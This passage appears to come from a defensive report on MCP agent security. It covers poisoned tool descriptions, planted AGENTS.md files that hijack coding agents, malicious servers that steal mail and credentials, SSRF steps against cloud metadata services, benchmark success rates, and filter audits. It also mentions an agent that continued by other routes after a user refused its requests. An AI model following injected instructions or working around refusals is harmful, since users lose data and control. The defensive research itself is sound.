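Wang and colleagues were mainly concerned with money, since a server that charges per call can take business from its competitors. But the server that gets called also receives the call's arguments, which may contain private data, and writes the result that the model reads next. Prompt injection filters are poorly suited to stopping this, because a boast contains no instruction. It's also hard to distinguish honest marketing from dishonest marketing.

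### Redirection in the server's own code

In all these attacks the model does something the user didn't want, but a malicious server can act against the user even when the model behaves correctly. In September 2025 Koi Security reported one, a package called `postmark-mcp` that let agents send email. The Hacker News (2025) describes it as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild.

The package copied the name of an official library from the email service Postmark. Its developer uploaded it to npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages, on September 15, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, contained one new line of code that blind-copied every outgoing message to the attacker's address. The developer later deleted the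 package from npm, but it remained on computers where people had already installed it. Paubox reports 1,643 downloads. The number of victims is unclear, because that total includes the clean versions and a download doesn't mean anyone used the package.

In the GitHub case, a more resistant model could have ignored the hostile issue. That resistance wouldn't help with `postmark-mcp`, because the server adds the second recipient after it receives the model's call. If a user asks her agent to send a contract to her lawyer, the model writes a call with the lawyer's address and the right text, and never sees the added address. A confirmation dialog that displayed every argument in full would show only the lawyer's address. Pinning the tool's definition wouldn't help either, because the change was in the server's code.

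Users can defend themselves as they would with any software package, by checking who published it, pinning it to one version and having someone review the code before each update. Those who stayed on version 1.0.15 did not get the malicious line, but users of a hosted server cannot choose to stay on an old version.

### What the user sees when approving a call

Many hosts ask the user to approve each tool call. The user could have stopped the GitHub attack at this step by refusing to let the agent read the private repositories or open the pull request, but would have had to recognize that something was wrong.

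According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Even a complete list of arguments leaves out the earlier steps that explain where the data came from. A request to open a pull request in the user's own public repository looks harmless unless the user knows that its text came from a private repository.

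Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether more information would help people review an agent's requests. They recruited 80 volunteers, who each saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's original instructions. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. The auditor was an approved recipient and the file had an ordinary name.

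| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

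Giving reviewers more information clearly helped, although they took about twice as long. The benefit of spelling out the consequence is less certain, since the difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. People would probably do worse in everyday use, where attacks are rare and they don't expect half the requests to be unsafe.

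### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. To test how closely people read the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

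The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But they caught only 13.6% of the commands, so even a much more careful group would have missed most of them. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands, and since August 2026 it has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans.

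Many users no longer see permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, according to Anthropic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those reports the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). One such prompt was for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

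Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. In an attack, the injected text stays in the context after a refusal, so the model may well try a different tool for the same purpose.

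People seem to pay attention when a request is more substantial. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about the plan's quality, not its safety, but they suggest that users read the plans. Human approval would probably work better if hosts asked for it only on calls that send data out or can't be undone, and showed where the data came from.

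## How often do these attacks succeed, and do text filters help?

In four benchmarks published between August 2025 and October 2026, the average success rate of attacks on MCP-connected agents ranged from about 35% to 65%. Against a single model, the rate can vary from near zero for one kind of attack to nearly 100% for another. The newest models are much better at ignoring injected text, but few of the tests that support this involved MCP.

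*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested only poisoned tool descriptions. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of attacks, but on models that are now mostly out of date. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) included newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | Models | Test cases | What counts as success | Average success (range across models) |
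|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPTox | 20 model settings | 1,348 | The model chooses a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wants | 36.5% (5.1% to 72.8%) |
| MSB | 10 | 2,000 | An inspection of the agent's workspace finds the intended damage or leak | 40.4% (19.7% to 60.9%) |
| MCP-SafetyBench | 13 | 245, each run three times | An automatic check finds signs of the attack in the record of the run | 39.9% (29.8% to 48.2%) |
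| COPEX | 9 | 125, each run three times | An automatic check or a second language model judges that the attack worked | 64.4% (44.3% to 81.6%) |

### Poisoned tool descriptions

MCPTox took the tools of 45 real servers and added one poisoned tool at a time. The researchers gave the model all the tool descriptions and an ordinary user request, then recorded which calls it wrote. They did not count a call to the poisoned tool itself as a successful attack, because such a call isn't stealthy.

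The most effective descriptions, which worked 46.7% of the time, made the model change an argument in a call the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email. Descriptions that introduced a false background rule, such as a requirement to read a private key before any file operation, worked 26.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder to notice because the call still matches the user's request.

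Models rarely recognized the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the poisoned text. That protects the user for the moment, but it doesn't warn them that a malicious server is connected.

An attack's wording and placement also greatly affect its success rate. The researchers moved attacks from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that puts hostile text in tool results, into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for MCPTox. The older attacks contained only an instruction, while the new ones also specified when to follow it and gave a plausible reason. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attack was badly written for the place where the model read it.

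### What the averages combine

In MSB, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 37.2% of the time on average, but the rates for most of the attacks were not close to that average. GPT-5 obeyed tool results that impersonated the user 0.3% of the time, but it supplied arguments that tools didn't need 98.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give the language model's name as an example of such an argument, which is not sensitive information. An attacker could use the same method to ask for something valuable, but a model that gives its own name will not necessarily hand over a private key.

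In MCP-SafetyBench, attacks that altered messages inside the host succeeded 81.9% of the time, and forged identity information worked in every trial on all 13 models. But someone who can alter messages inside the host has already compromised the user's application, so these results are weak evidence of what a stranger could do by sending an email. One form of tool poisoning, which redirected calls to another tool, succeeded 70.6% of the time, while the other forms averaged 19.1%.

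The tasks in MCP-SafetyBench were also hard for the models, which completed only 9% to 21% of them under attack. Some attacks may have failed because the agent got stuck before it reached the relevant step.

All three 2025 benchmarks found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. In MCPTox, turning on reasoning in Qwen3 models raised the attack success rate by 27.8 percentage points. A plausible reason is that many attacks need a model that can follow complicated instructions and use tools well. But this isn't a general rule. In COPEX, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest attack success rate of the nine models, at 44.3%, well below two small models that can run on a single workstation (61.1% and 64.5%). GPT-5.5 was at 67.5% and Grok 4.3 at 81.6%. How a developer trains a model probably affects its vulnerability more than how capable the model is.

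### Attacks the model never sees

Birhan and colleagues tested different models in an otherwise identical agent. They included attacks on the client, the server and the network connection as well as attacks through text. Opus 4.7 resisted every direct prompt injection and every injection hidden in a file. But it did no better than the other models against an attack that secretly redirected the client's connection to a different address. That attack succeeded every time because the redirection happened outside the model's context, so the model had no chance to refuse.

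Opus 4.7's 44.3% depends on how many attacks of each kind the researchers chose to include, so it isn't the chance that the model will obey a hostile email. A server that imitated a legitimate one succeeded in 94.8% of trials across the nine models. Better training can't help when a model has only a server's name and description to go on, so the host needs to check the server's identity some other way.

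### What newer models score

Most of the recent figures come from system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about their models' abilities and safety. Anthropic published unusually detailed results when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

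Claude Opus 5, also from 2026, did much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers allowed up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on all its prompt injection tests but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next upgrade on November 9.

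These are a developer's results for its own models, and they don't cover poisoned tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli tested those independently, as described earlier, and found very large differences between models. The choice of model is therefore an important defence, but many hosts let users choose cheaper or older ones.

### How a small rate grows

An attacker can usually send many emails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance that the next attempt will fail, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

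The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for one, ten and 100 attempts in another Gray Swan test, which can be compared with this formula:

| Attempts | Predicted if attempts are independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but overestimates the success rate for 100, likely because the attempts were not independent. Some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others, so after many failures the next attempt was less likely than average to succeed. The success rate still rose from below 5% for one attempt to 63% for 100.

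If attempts were independent, Opus 5's rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.13% per attempt. An attacker would then have about a 13% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 74% chance in 1,000. The Opus 4.5 results suggest that these estimates are too high for repeated attacks on one target. But an attacker can also send the same email to thousands of people. If it works on one user's assistant, it may well work on others that run the same model, so many people could be harmed at once.

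### Why the rates are hard to compare

All three 2025 benchmarks tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks against it succeeded 59.7% of the time in MCPTox, 45.3% in MCP-SafetyBench and 30.3% in MSB. The attack chains described in the previous section succeeded against it 71% of the time. These differences come from the tests rather than from changes in the model's resistance.

The tests differ in how far they follow an attack. MCPTox stops once the model has written the call, so it can count an attack that a real server would have rejected. MSB runs the tools and checks the result. MCPSecBench tests complete products, whose own instructions and safeguards may block an attack that would succeed against the underlying model. The scoring method also matters, even when the attacks are identical. Birhan and colleagues scored six attacks in two ways and got an average of 76.7% with fixed checks and 83.3%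 with a language model as judge.

The Opus 4.5 results show that the number of attempts also matters. MCP-SafetyBench and COPEX repeat each case three times but report averages over all runs, not the chance that at least one of the three succeeds.

The most important difference may be whether the attacker adapts. MCPTox, MSB, MCP-SafetyBench and COPEX use attacks that are fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can rewrite the text after a failure and try again. A low success rate on a fixed benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a low success rate against people who are trying to beat that particular model.

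### A test of signed messages

Most of these studies test models. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tested whether changing MCP itself would help. They analysed an early version of the specification and identified three weaknesses:

- Servers declare their own capabilities, and clients have no authority against which to check those claims.
- In sampling, a server can send text with the role "user", and the protocol doesn't require hosts to show that it came from the server. None of the three hosts they examined did.
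- Results from one server can influence calls to another, and the specification doesn't define a boundary between them.

The test framework, ProtoAmp, puts the same tools behind MCP servers and behind ordinary function calls to compare the two. Of the 847 attack scenarios, 710 came from the existing benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and 137 were new. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024.

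The researchers then designed AttestMCP, an extension to the protocol. A certificate authority, run by a company such as Anthropic or Cursor, signs a statement of what each server may do. Every message carries a code that lets the client check which server sent it and whether anyone has changed it. A time limit and a one-time number stop an attacker from replaying an old message. Hosts must label each sampling request with the server that sent it, and the user must approve any flow of data between servers.

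| Attack | Ordinary function calls | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server influencing calls to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Injection through sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The certificates could stop a server from using a capability nobody had granted it. The message codes could stop forged, altered or replayed messages, and the labels could stop a sampling request from passing as the user's own words. But as with signed tool definitions, none of this makes a message's content safe. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that the protocol can't solve the problem of hostile text in legitimate content.

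The drop in the success rate of attacks through retrieved content, from 47.8% to 18.4%, is therefore surprising. The rule about data flow between servers probably explains much of it, since the rule can stop the model from using another server's tools to act on the retrieved text. The researchers did not test the parts of AttestMCP separately, so their results don't show how much the identity checks contributed.

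There are other reasons to doubt the headline result. AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user before data moves between servers, but elsewhere in the paper, attacks succeed 31.7% of the time under that setting, not 8.7%. The lower figure matches a stricter setting that bans such flows and cuts the share of tasks the agent completes from 94.2% to 61.8%. The overall figures are also inconsistent. If 52.8% is a weighted average of the rates for the four attack types, the same weights would give at least about 13.7% for AttestMCP, but the paper reports 12.4%. The researchers also assumed that users would read the approval prompts carefully, and they didn't test attackers who tried to get around the extension.

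The same paper is the source of a widely repeated claim that attacks succeed 78.3% of the time when an agent has five MCP servers. In this test, the attacker already controlled one of the five servers and the models were from 2024, so the figure is not an estimate of the risk to someone who connects five ordinary servers today. The rate was 47.8% with one server, 58.4% with two and 67.1% with three. Risk plausibly grows with the number of servers, because a hostile server then has more tools to misuse, but the paper doesn't report the number of trials for each configuration.

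### Warnings, detectors and scanners

The simplest defence is to warn the model. Zong and colleagues added a short safety prompt to each user request, but the overall attack success rate fell only from 39.9% to 38.7%, which could be due to chance. The warning reduced credential theft by 21 percentage points but made attacks that used similar tool names more successful. Maloyan and Namiot instructed the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation, which had a larger effect, reducing the success rate of attacks across servers from 61.3% to 47.2%.

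A detector is a separate program that tries to recognize an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested one called MCIP, which uses a small language model trained on examples of risky tool use. It reduced the average attack success rate from 40.4% to 28.7%, but also reduced the share of user tasks completed from 56.5% to 48.9%. The tradeoff was especially poor for GPT-5, where attack success fell by about 4 percentage points and task completion by about 14.

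Birhan and colleagues got a larger reduction by having Claude Haiku 4.5 scan the text. One scanner checked the user's request, and another checked tool definitions and results before they reached the main model. Together, the scanners reduced the average success rate across eight attacks from 80.6% to 41.2%. Scanning only the request was slightly more effective than scanning only the tool text, but it wouldn't help much when the user's request is harmless and the hostile text arrives later.

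These reductions are rough estimates, because the researchers ran each scenario only once per setting. In one case, the success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 20% without scanners to 60% with both, a difference of two runs out of five. The experiment also had no harmless tasks, so it doesn't show how often the scanners would interfere with ordinary work. The attack that redirected the connection still succeeded every time, because neither scanner could detect it.

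### An audit of one layered filter

Developers often combine several filters so that one can catch what another misses. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, a layered system they had built. It combines fixed rules, a comparison with known attacks and harmless texts, and an optional review by a language model. When they first published results in April 2026, they reported the performance of the rules alone as that of the whole system. They later ran the system again on 5,000 texts and examined its individual decisions.

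CASCADE can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. Without the language model review, it blocked or referred 94.8% of the malicious texts and 11.7% of the harmless ones. In the same run, it blocked only 0.8% of the malicious texts and 1.5% of the harmless ones. CASCADE referred 68.5% of all texts to a person, which would be unworkable for a busy agent and would quickly lead to the approval fatigue described earlier.

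The system blocked few texts, and mostly by accident. Its main blocking rule stopped firing after the first 48 texts because the system changed its own threshold. All later blocks came from a component designed to check outputs, which was mistakenly reading the first 100 characters of each input. It reacted to words such as "password" and blocked a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

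The test texts also made detection look easier than it was. About two-thirds of them were wrapped in one of five standard templates, and the malicious templates themselves contained telltale phrases. A simple rule applied only to the start of each text caught 72.8% of the attacks with no false alarms. On distinct texts without templates, CASCADE flagged 85.8% of the malicious ones and 21.1% of the harmless ones. These figures are probably still optimistic, because the researchers had used the same collection to develop the system.

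Adding the language model cut the share of texts referred to a person from 68.5% to 38.6%, but raised the share of harmless texts the system blocked from 1.5% to 4.7%. The model took about 2.5 seconds for each text it reviewed.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found similar gaps in the reporting of six other filters. Only three had a usable false alarm rate. The best of these, MindGuard, caught 91.2% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.9%, but it needs access to the model's internal calculations, which users of most commercial models don't have.

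Even at those rates, most alarms could be false because real attacks are rare. If an agent read 10,000 tool results and ten were hostile, a filter with MindGuard's rates would catch about nine of them and flag about 90 harmless results, so only one alarm in 11 would be real.

### Attackers who adapt to the filter

None of the detector tests above involved an attacker who tried to evade the detector. The experiment on persuasive tool descriptions in the previous section comes closer, because the researchers chose the least suspicious wordings, and the most effective kind was never detected.

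Repeated attempts can also defeat safeguards. In the tests of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports a success rate by the 200th attempt of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

An attacker who knows how a filter works can exploit its weaknesses. The COPEX scanner checks a tool's definition only when the host first registers it, so it would miss a later change, though pinning would catch that. It also reads only a limited length of text and lets text through if it fails. An attacker who has a copy of the filter can test new wordings in private until one passes.

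Filters are worth using where false alarms are tolerable, because they stop careless attacks and make careful ones harder to carry out. But they shouldn't be the only protection for an agent that can send private data or delete files. A limit on what the agent may do is harder to evade by rewording the attack, because the limit doesn't depend on recognizing it.

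## How are credentials taken from machines, tools and servers?

An attacker who copies an agent's credentials can use them from any computer, without the agent, for as long as they work, whereas an attacker who only redirects the agent has to act through it.

The best defence depends on where the secret is. On the user's machine, it may be in a settings file, an environment variable or a key file. Secrets also get into the model's context through pasted text, tool arguments and tool results, and hosts may copy all of these into logs. A remote server often stores its users' credentials together, so one break-in can expose many users' credentials.

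### Secrets on the user's machine

A local MCP server usually gets its credentials from environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. These values often come from a plain text file, usually named `.env`. The security company Trend Micro found that developers frequently kept sensitive MCP credentials in such files. A malicious local server could normally read these files, as well as the host's settings file.

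The security firm Apiiro found malicious local servers in use, according to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026). The servers posed as tools for traders on two crypto exchanges, Lighter and Aster. A user had to copy one from GitHub and add it to an agent such as Claude or Cursor. When the agent launched the server on Windows, hidden code downloaded a program that steals credentials and another that replaces any crypto address the user copies with one belonging to the attackers.

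In Apiiro's test, the malware started before the agent's first tool call, so an approval prompt would have come too late. A more resistant model wouldn't have helped either, because the attack contained no instructions for the model.

The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900, although this figure doesn't measure the victims' losses. Someone also emptied three other wallets within three minutes after they received just enough money to cover fees. Apiiro takes this as a sign that the attackers had the keys.

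Users could easily have mistaken the servers for popular projects. One of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to be fake.

### Sandboxes and secret stores

A sandbox is the most direct defence against a malicious local server. A currency converter, for example, needs access to one source of exchange rates and to none of the user's files. If the sandbox allowed only that access, the converter couldn't open the settings file, and if it got a key some other way, it couldn't send the key anywhere else.

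When a host offers to install a local server with one click, MCP's security rules require the host to show the user the exact command first. The rules recommend running the server in a sandbox but do not require it. The command alone is weak evidence of whether the server is safe, because it can look the same whether the server's code is harmless or malicious.

Sandboxes are less effective when a server needs a powerful key to do its job. A mail server must have the mail key and contact the mail provider, so a malicious one could misuse the mailbox without breaking the sandbox's rules.

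A secret store keeps keys encrypted and releases them only to approved programs. The settings file then contains a reference instead of the key. In a similar arrangement, which Trend Micro considers the safest in theory, the client obtains an OAuth token when it needs one and keeps it in a vault.

A credential store protects against programs that search the disk for keys. It also keeps keys out of backups and out of code that developers accidentally publish. It protects less against malware running as the user, which may be able to request a key from an unlocked store or copy it from another program's memory. A sandbox can block those attempts, so the two defences work best together.

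### Planted instructions for coding agents

An attacker may not need malware if the user's own agent can read and change the settings. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a coding agent on a customer's computer that tried to install a known malicious package. The agent got the instruction from an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder, where it had started its session.

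Coding agents are designed to follow instruction files. They read the ones in their working folder when they start, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). Codex, Cursor and other agents share the `AGENTS.md` format for these files. Since September 2026, Claude Code has also read `AGENTS.md` files if it doesn't find a file in its own format. Forever Security reports that a website can save a file with any name and content in the Downloads folder without a click from the user.

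The company said it stopped the agent before any malicious code ran, but it couldn't determine how the file got there (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). In its own tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code. The planted instructions made agents either register an attacker's MCP server or send their traffic to an attacker's address.

If the agent registers a new server, the attacker gains a lasting route into its context. Redirecting the agent's traffic exposes a credential directly, because each request a coding agent sends to the company that runs its model carries a token or key. An attacker who receives the request instead gets both the credential and the text. The attacker could then forward each request to the real company, so the user might not notice.

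The evidence so far is one incident and some tests, all from a company that sells monitoring for AI agents. But the mechanism is simple and fits what is known about how agents treat text.

Users can reduce the risk by starting agents only in folders they control. David also recommends treating instruction files like code that is about to run. Forever Security argues that a patch can't simply remove the problem, because the attack relies on how the tools are meant to work. Vendors could still do a lot to limit the damage. A host could ask the user before following instructions from an unfamiliar folder, and a sandbox could stop the agent from changing its own server list or the address it sends requests to.

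### Secrets in the context

Once a secret is in the context, the model can copy it into any tool argument, and the server that receives the call gets the secret. This is how Cursor's agent leaked a private key in the addition-tool demonstration described earlier. The company that runs the model also receives the context. The host may save the context in a log or conversation history, where the secret can remain long after the task ends.

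Users may give an agent a secret by pasting an API key into the chat and asking it to set up a service. The agent may also open a `.env` file while looking for the cause of an error.

The malicious `postmark-mcp` server copied its users' outgoing mail to an attacker. The messages included password resets, according to Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem*. A reset link is a temporary credential, because whoever opens it first may be able to choose the new password.

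The July 2026 redesign of MCP created another possible leak. Because the protocol no longer has sessions, a server that needs to remember something between requests, such as a shopping basket, issues an identifier for it. The model receives this identifier in a tool result and passes it as an argument in later calls. If the server treats the identifier as proof of identity, anyone who finds it in a log can use the user's basket. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* describes the same mistake with session identifiers. MCP's security rules prohibit using identifiers this way and recommend that servers link each one to the authenticated user and reject it from anyone else.

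The best protection is to keep credentials out of the model's context. OAuth already does this for remote servers, because the client sends the access token outside the text that the model reads and writes. A local server can read its key directly and return only the result. Hosts can also prevent agents from opening files likely to contain keys.

Software that removes secrets from logs can recognize many API keys by their format, but it can miss passwords, which can be almost any text. A user who has pasted a key into a conversation should replace the key, because deleting the message may not delete every copy.

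### The Mittwald breach

Remote servers often need to store credentials. An MCP server that gives access to another company's service must not forward the token the client sent, so it needs a separate credential for that service and may end up with one for every user.

An attacker doesn't need a language model to attack this store. PortSwigger points out that an MCP server is a web API that accepts requests from any client that can send them, and it can have the same vulnerabilities as any other API.

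In autumn 2026, someone exploited a flaw in an MCP server run by Mittwald, a German web hosting company. Customers used the server to connect AI assistants to mStudio, the control panel for their websites. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarizes a timeline that Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published on November 7.

The attacker first tested the flaw on October 21. Over the next few days he created test accounts and used the platform much like an ordinary customer, which helped disguise his preparations. On October 27 he registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on November 4, locked the attacker's first account and switched off the MCP server.

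The attacker had read the session tokens of customers who used the server. A website gives a user's browser or program a session token after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every request. Each stolen token gave access to every project its owner could open in mStudio. Mittwald found 56 compromised customer projects.

Mittwald revoked all the tokens and blocked customers' API keys as a precaution. It also blocked the affected projects, and it disabled mStudio logins and remote access through SSH for about two days. The company said the attacker had not read any passwords and that it had found no customer data published online. It told affected customers individually whether the attacker had retrieved their files, databases or mailboxes, according to KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026).

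Mittwald had not explained the flaw by November 13. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that it was unclear whether the mistake was in the company's own code or in an open-source MCP library. A flaw in a library could affect every server that uses it, including those of other companies.

Meyer believes the attacker used AI, because some steps in the logs are only seconds apart and a person would have taken much longer. That is weak evidence, since ordinary scripts are also fast.

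On the night before November 12, attackers exploited a different flaw, in Mittwald's company website. The company again shut down mStudio and SSH access. It found no sign that the attackers had reached its internal systems. It restored both services the next day but left the MCP server offline.

### Other servers that exposed credentials

Chainstack, which runs blockchain nodes for its customers, reported a breach that began on October 26, the day before the attack on Mittwald succeeded. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* describes how the attacker entered through a test installation of the monitoring program Grafana, which still had its default administrator password. From there, the attacker reached an internal MCP server that required no authentication and had full control over a cluster of development machines.

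The attacker then obtained the credentials that Chainstack's machines used to identify themselves, which gave him access to parts of the live system. A key to the company's private network gave him a route to the database. Chainstack found no sign that he had exploited a software vulnerability. Its developers had apparently relied on the internal network to keep outsiders away from the MCP server, but one default password let him get past that protection.

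In November, an attacker stole credentials from Airbyte, a company that copies data between its customers' applications and databases. Its chief executive names an MCP server with insufficient security controls as one of two weaknesses that let the attacker in (Tricot, 2026, *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*). For about 20% of its cloud customers, Airbyte either confirmed that the attacker had read stored credentials or could not rule it out. It found no evidence that the attacker had taken the data it copies for customers.

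The attacker also gained the ability to publish Airbyte's software. On November 25 he released altered versions that could send users' credentials to an outside server. These versions were available for only a few hours, but they extended the attack from one company's store to other people's machines.

A company that hosts MCP servers for others is an even more attractive target. Ferry's *From Path Traversal to Supply Chain Compromise* describes a configuration bug at one such company that exposed an administrative credential with excessive permissions. The bug put the keys of more than 3,000 hosted servers at risk before the company fixed it.

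Trend Micro's *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit* reports that the number of exposed MCP servers, all possible targets, almost tripled within a few months.

Operators can reduce the damage by storing fewer credentials and limiting what each one permits. Encrypting stored tokens helps if an attacker copies the database, but if the server can decrypt them, so can an attacker who controls it. An internal MCP server needs its own authentication, and it shouldn't have administrator rights unless its job requires them.

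### Requests to internal addresses

An attacker can sometimes obtain a server's credentials without breaking into it, by making it fetch an address the attacker chooses. This is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). It is especially dangerous in a cloud data centre, where a machine can usually request temporary credentials from a metadata service at an internal address. Outsiders can't reach that address directly, so the service may accept any request that comes from the machine.

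An attack through an MCP tool could work as follows:

1. A tool that fetches web pages receives the internal address as its argument. The address may come from hostile text that the agent has read, or the attacker may call the server directly.
2. The server sends a request to that address from inside its own network.
3. The metadata service returns the machine's cloud credentials.
4. The server passes them on as the tool's result.

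An attacker who called the server directly now has the credentials. If the attacker used someone else's agent, the credentials are in that agent's context, and the attacker still needs a way to get them out. Some cloud providers require a special header on requests to the metadata service, which stops many simple versions of the attack.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found SSRF flaws in the MCP servers of five organizations. Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had all fixed the flaws by early October 2026. Mohiuddin said five US federal servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still had unresolved findings.

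Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases did not check which internet address it was about to contact, and it did not adequately restrict redirects, which send a program from one address to another. An attacker could therefore use a specially written argument to make it contact internal systems. The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, had a severity rating of 8.0 out of 10.

JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documents, one only from approved domains and the other from any address. The bank had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so a later change introduced the flaw.

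Mohiuddin had predicted in May that unrelated teams would keep making this mistake, because MCP servers often build web requests from input the agent supplies. Five cases from one researcher's reports support his view that the flaw isn't due to one team's carelessness, but they don't show how common it is.

MCP also creates SSRF risks during login, when the client or the authorization server may have to fetch a document from an address that someone else supplied:

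| What makes the request | Who supplies the address | Why it makes the request |
|---|---|---|
| An MCP server | The agent or another caller | To carry out a tool call |
| An MCP client | The MCP server | To find out where and how the user logs in |
| An authorization server | The client | To read a description of the client |

When a client asks where to log in, a malicious server can respond with an internal address. A client on the user's laptop could then send requests to other programs on the laptop or to devices on the home network, and a client in a hosted assistant could send them to the assistant company's metadata service. The attacker may learn the response from an error message or a later step of the login. Malicious servers can also interfere with the login itself. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes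 a flaw in MCP's official Python library that allowed this until a recent fix.

The safest fix is to let the program contact only a short list of approved hosts, as Weaviate now does for its Google module. A tool that reads arbitrary web pages can't use such a list, so it has to block internal addresses instead. Checking the name in the link isn't enough, because the domain's owner can point it at a harmless address during the check and at an internal one a moment later. Google's fix includes a guard against this trick, which is called DNS rebinding. The program must also check every redirect.

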